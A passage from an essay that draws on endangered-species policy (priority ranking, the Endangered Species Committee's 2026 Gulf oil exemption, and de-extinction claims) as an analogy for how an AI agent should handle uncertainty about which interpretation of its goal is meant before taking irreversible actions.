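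The ranking also depends on whether related species survive. If the beetle's relative has an even chance of dying out, the beetle may become the only species with the 18 shared traits. Helping the beetle then saves an expected 0.4 × (2 + 0.5 × 18) = 4.4 traits, which returns it to the top of the list. An agency that ranks each species without considering its relatives will miss this.

Agencies rarely have a list of useful traits, so they can instead use the evolutionary tree and give priority to species with few close relatives. This works to the extent that distant relatives differ in ways that turn out to matter. It can fail when unrelated species evolve the same trait, or when a useful trait appears in only one of two close relatives. Agencies that use the tree don't have to predict which traits people will want, but they must still judge what makes two species different. Ranking menus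 by the number of their options raised the same difficulty.

### Who decides that the cost is too high

Laws have to specify who may let a species go extinct. The US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species. Congress amended the Act in 1978 to allow exemptions in extreme cases where a project could not be reconciled with a species' survival, according to Earthjustice's *'Extinction Committee' Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*.

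A committee of six federal officials and one person from each affected state decides on exemptions. Its nickname is the "God Squad". The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out what the committee ordinarily has to find:

- The project has no reasonable and prudent alternative.
- Its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action.
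- It matters to a region or to the whole country.
- The applicant has followed the rules in good faith.

This is close to the process that Randall and Farmer wanted. The Act protects species by default, and anyone who wants an exception has to justify it. The committee granted exemptions through this process only in 1979 and 1992. The second was for logging in northern spotted owl habitat in Oregon, as Brown (2026) reports in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*.

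On March 31, 2026, the committee voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico because the Secretary of Defense had found this necessary for national security. It was the first exemption on those grounds. Kranz (2026), in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, called this uncharted legal territory and noted that the committee ordinarily meets only to consider an application. The committee's order, in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), relies on a clause under which it "shall grant" an exemption after such a finding. The committee concluded that its usual standards did not apply.

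Rice's whale is one of the species at stake. Government scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 were left, and in 2025 they found that, without precautions, oil and gas activities in the Gulf could jeopardize the species' survival. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease may last 40 years.

The order keeps measures for avoiding or reducing harm that were already part of the programme. The Congressional Research Service describes these as measures that the agencies had required before they consulted wildlife officials. On that reading, the order may not keep protections that the consultation added.

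The exemption has been hard to challenge. In June a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the 2025 analysis because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*). On November 23 another judge dismissed a challenge to the exemption itself, ruling that such cases belong in the federal appeals courts (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026). The judge didn't decide whether the exemption was lawful. Related cases are before one of those appeals courts, the Fifth Circuit.

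Under Bishop's rule, society estimates the cost of preservation and decides whether it is too much to bear. The national-security route doesn't require this. Oil companies had been operating under the safeguards, and the Secretary mainly argued that lawsuits might halt production in future, which would disrupt military operations and benefit countries such as Iran and Russia. Like the case for preservation, this argument rests on a large and uncertain loss, so a rule that prioritizes avoiding the worst case gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which worst case counts.

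### Whether extinction can be undone

The discussion so far has treated extinction as irreversible. In 1977 Bishop thought genetic engineers might one day re-create extinct species, but he believed policy had to assume they couldn't. In 2025 the company Colossal claimed it had brought back the dire wolf. Whether such a claim is true depends partly on what a species is, just as whether a robot can undo kicking a bucket of water depends on what matters about the water.

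If a species is a genome, it returns when living animals carry its DNA, which scientists could check by comparing the new animals' DNA with old samples. But a wild population contains many slightly different genomes, so a copy of one animal's DNA would restore only a small part of what was lost.

If a species is a set of traits, engineers may be able to restore it by editing a living relative's DNA until the resulting animal looks and behaves like the extinct one. This standard is easier to meet because most of the relative's DNA can stay unchanged. But someone has to choose which traits count, and a company that wants to announce a success has a reason to choose the ones it can produce.

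If a species is a historical lineage, its members have to descend from earlier members. An animal edited to resemble an extinct species descends from the relative whose cells the engineers used, so the extinct lineage would still have ended even if the DNA matched exactly. A clone grown from frozen cells of the extinct species would be a harder case, since those cells came from the lineage itself.

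People who value a species for different reasons will accept different substitutes. A breeder who wants one gene for disease resistance may need only a stored sample. Someone who would pay to know that the blue whale still exists may not accept an edited animal of another species, however much it looks like a blue whale.

Suppose the forest agent believes that, if it clears the forest and the species interpretation is right, scientists can restore everything that mattered with probability *r*, immediately and at no cost. Clearing now is then worth 8 − 6 × (1 − *r*), which is more than the 7.2 from waiting a year and learning the truth only if *r* is above about 0.87. So the agent should wait if there is more than about a 13% chance that the species interpretation is about lineages, even if the technology can reproduce every genome and trait.

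Genetic engineers also can't resurrect a species that nobody knew existed, as Bishop pointed out. Bishop and Scott report that most estimates put the number of species in the tens of millions, of which scientists have described between one and two million. When someone clears an old forest, most of the species that disappear may therefore leave no sample from which to restore them.

### From species to interpretations

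Conservationists can preserve a species without knowing what it is good for, because they can identify and count it. The counts of 50 condors and 51 whales showed the danger while people still had time to act. If a species dies out anyway, later surveys can show that it is gone.

An agent has no such count for the interpretations of its goal. It can list the ones it knows, but it can't measure how many it has missed. When it clears the forest, it may make an unlisted interpretation impossible to serve, and it won't find out unless someone later thinks of that interpretation. So it may never build up a record of past mistakes like the one that helps conservationists improve their methods.

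Preserving an interpretation can also require a larger sacrifice than preserving a species. Ciriacy-Wantrup expected the safe minimum standard to be inexpensive in most cases, because a small remnant is enough to prevent extinction and can later grow. Under some interpretations, a small remnant isn't enough. If the instruction to protect the forest was meant to protect the nearby town's water, keeping a tenth of the trees might protect only about a tenth of the supply, and later regrowth wouldn't make up for the shortage in a dry year.

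The precedent is most useful when conservationists protect places instead of individual species. Bishop thought economists should study what it would cost to preserve examples of the world's major ecosystems. Preserving an intact ecosystem also preserves its undiscovered species. Similarly, an agent that leaves the old forest standing can still serve any unlisted interpretation that depends on the forest. Leaving the forest standing doesn't help with interpretations that depend on something else, such as the bare land downstream where the town plans to build its reservoir.
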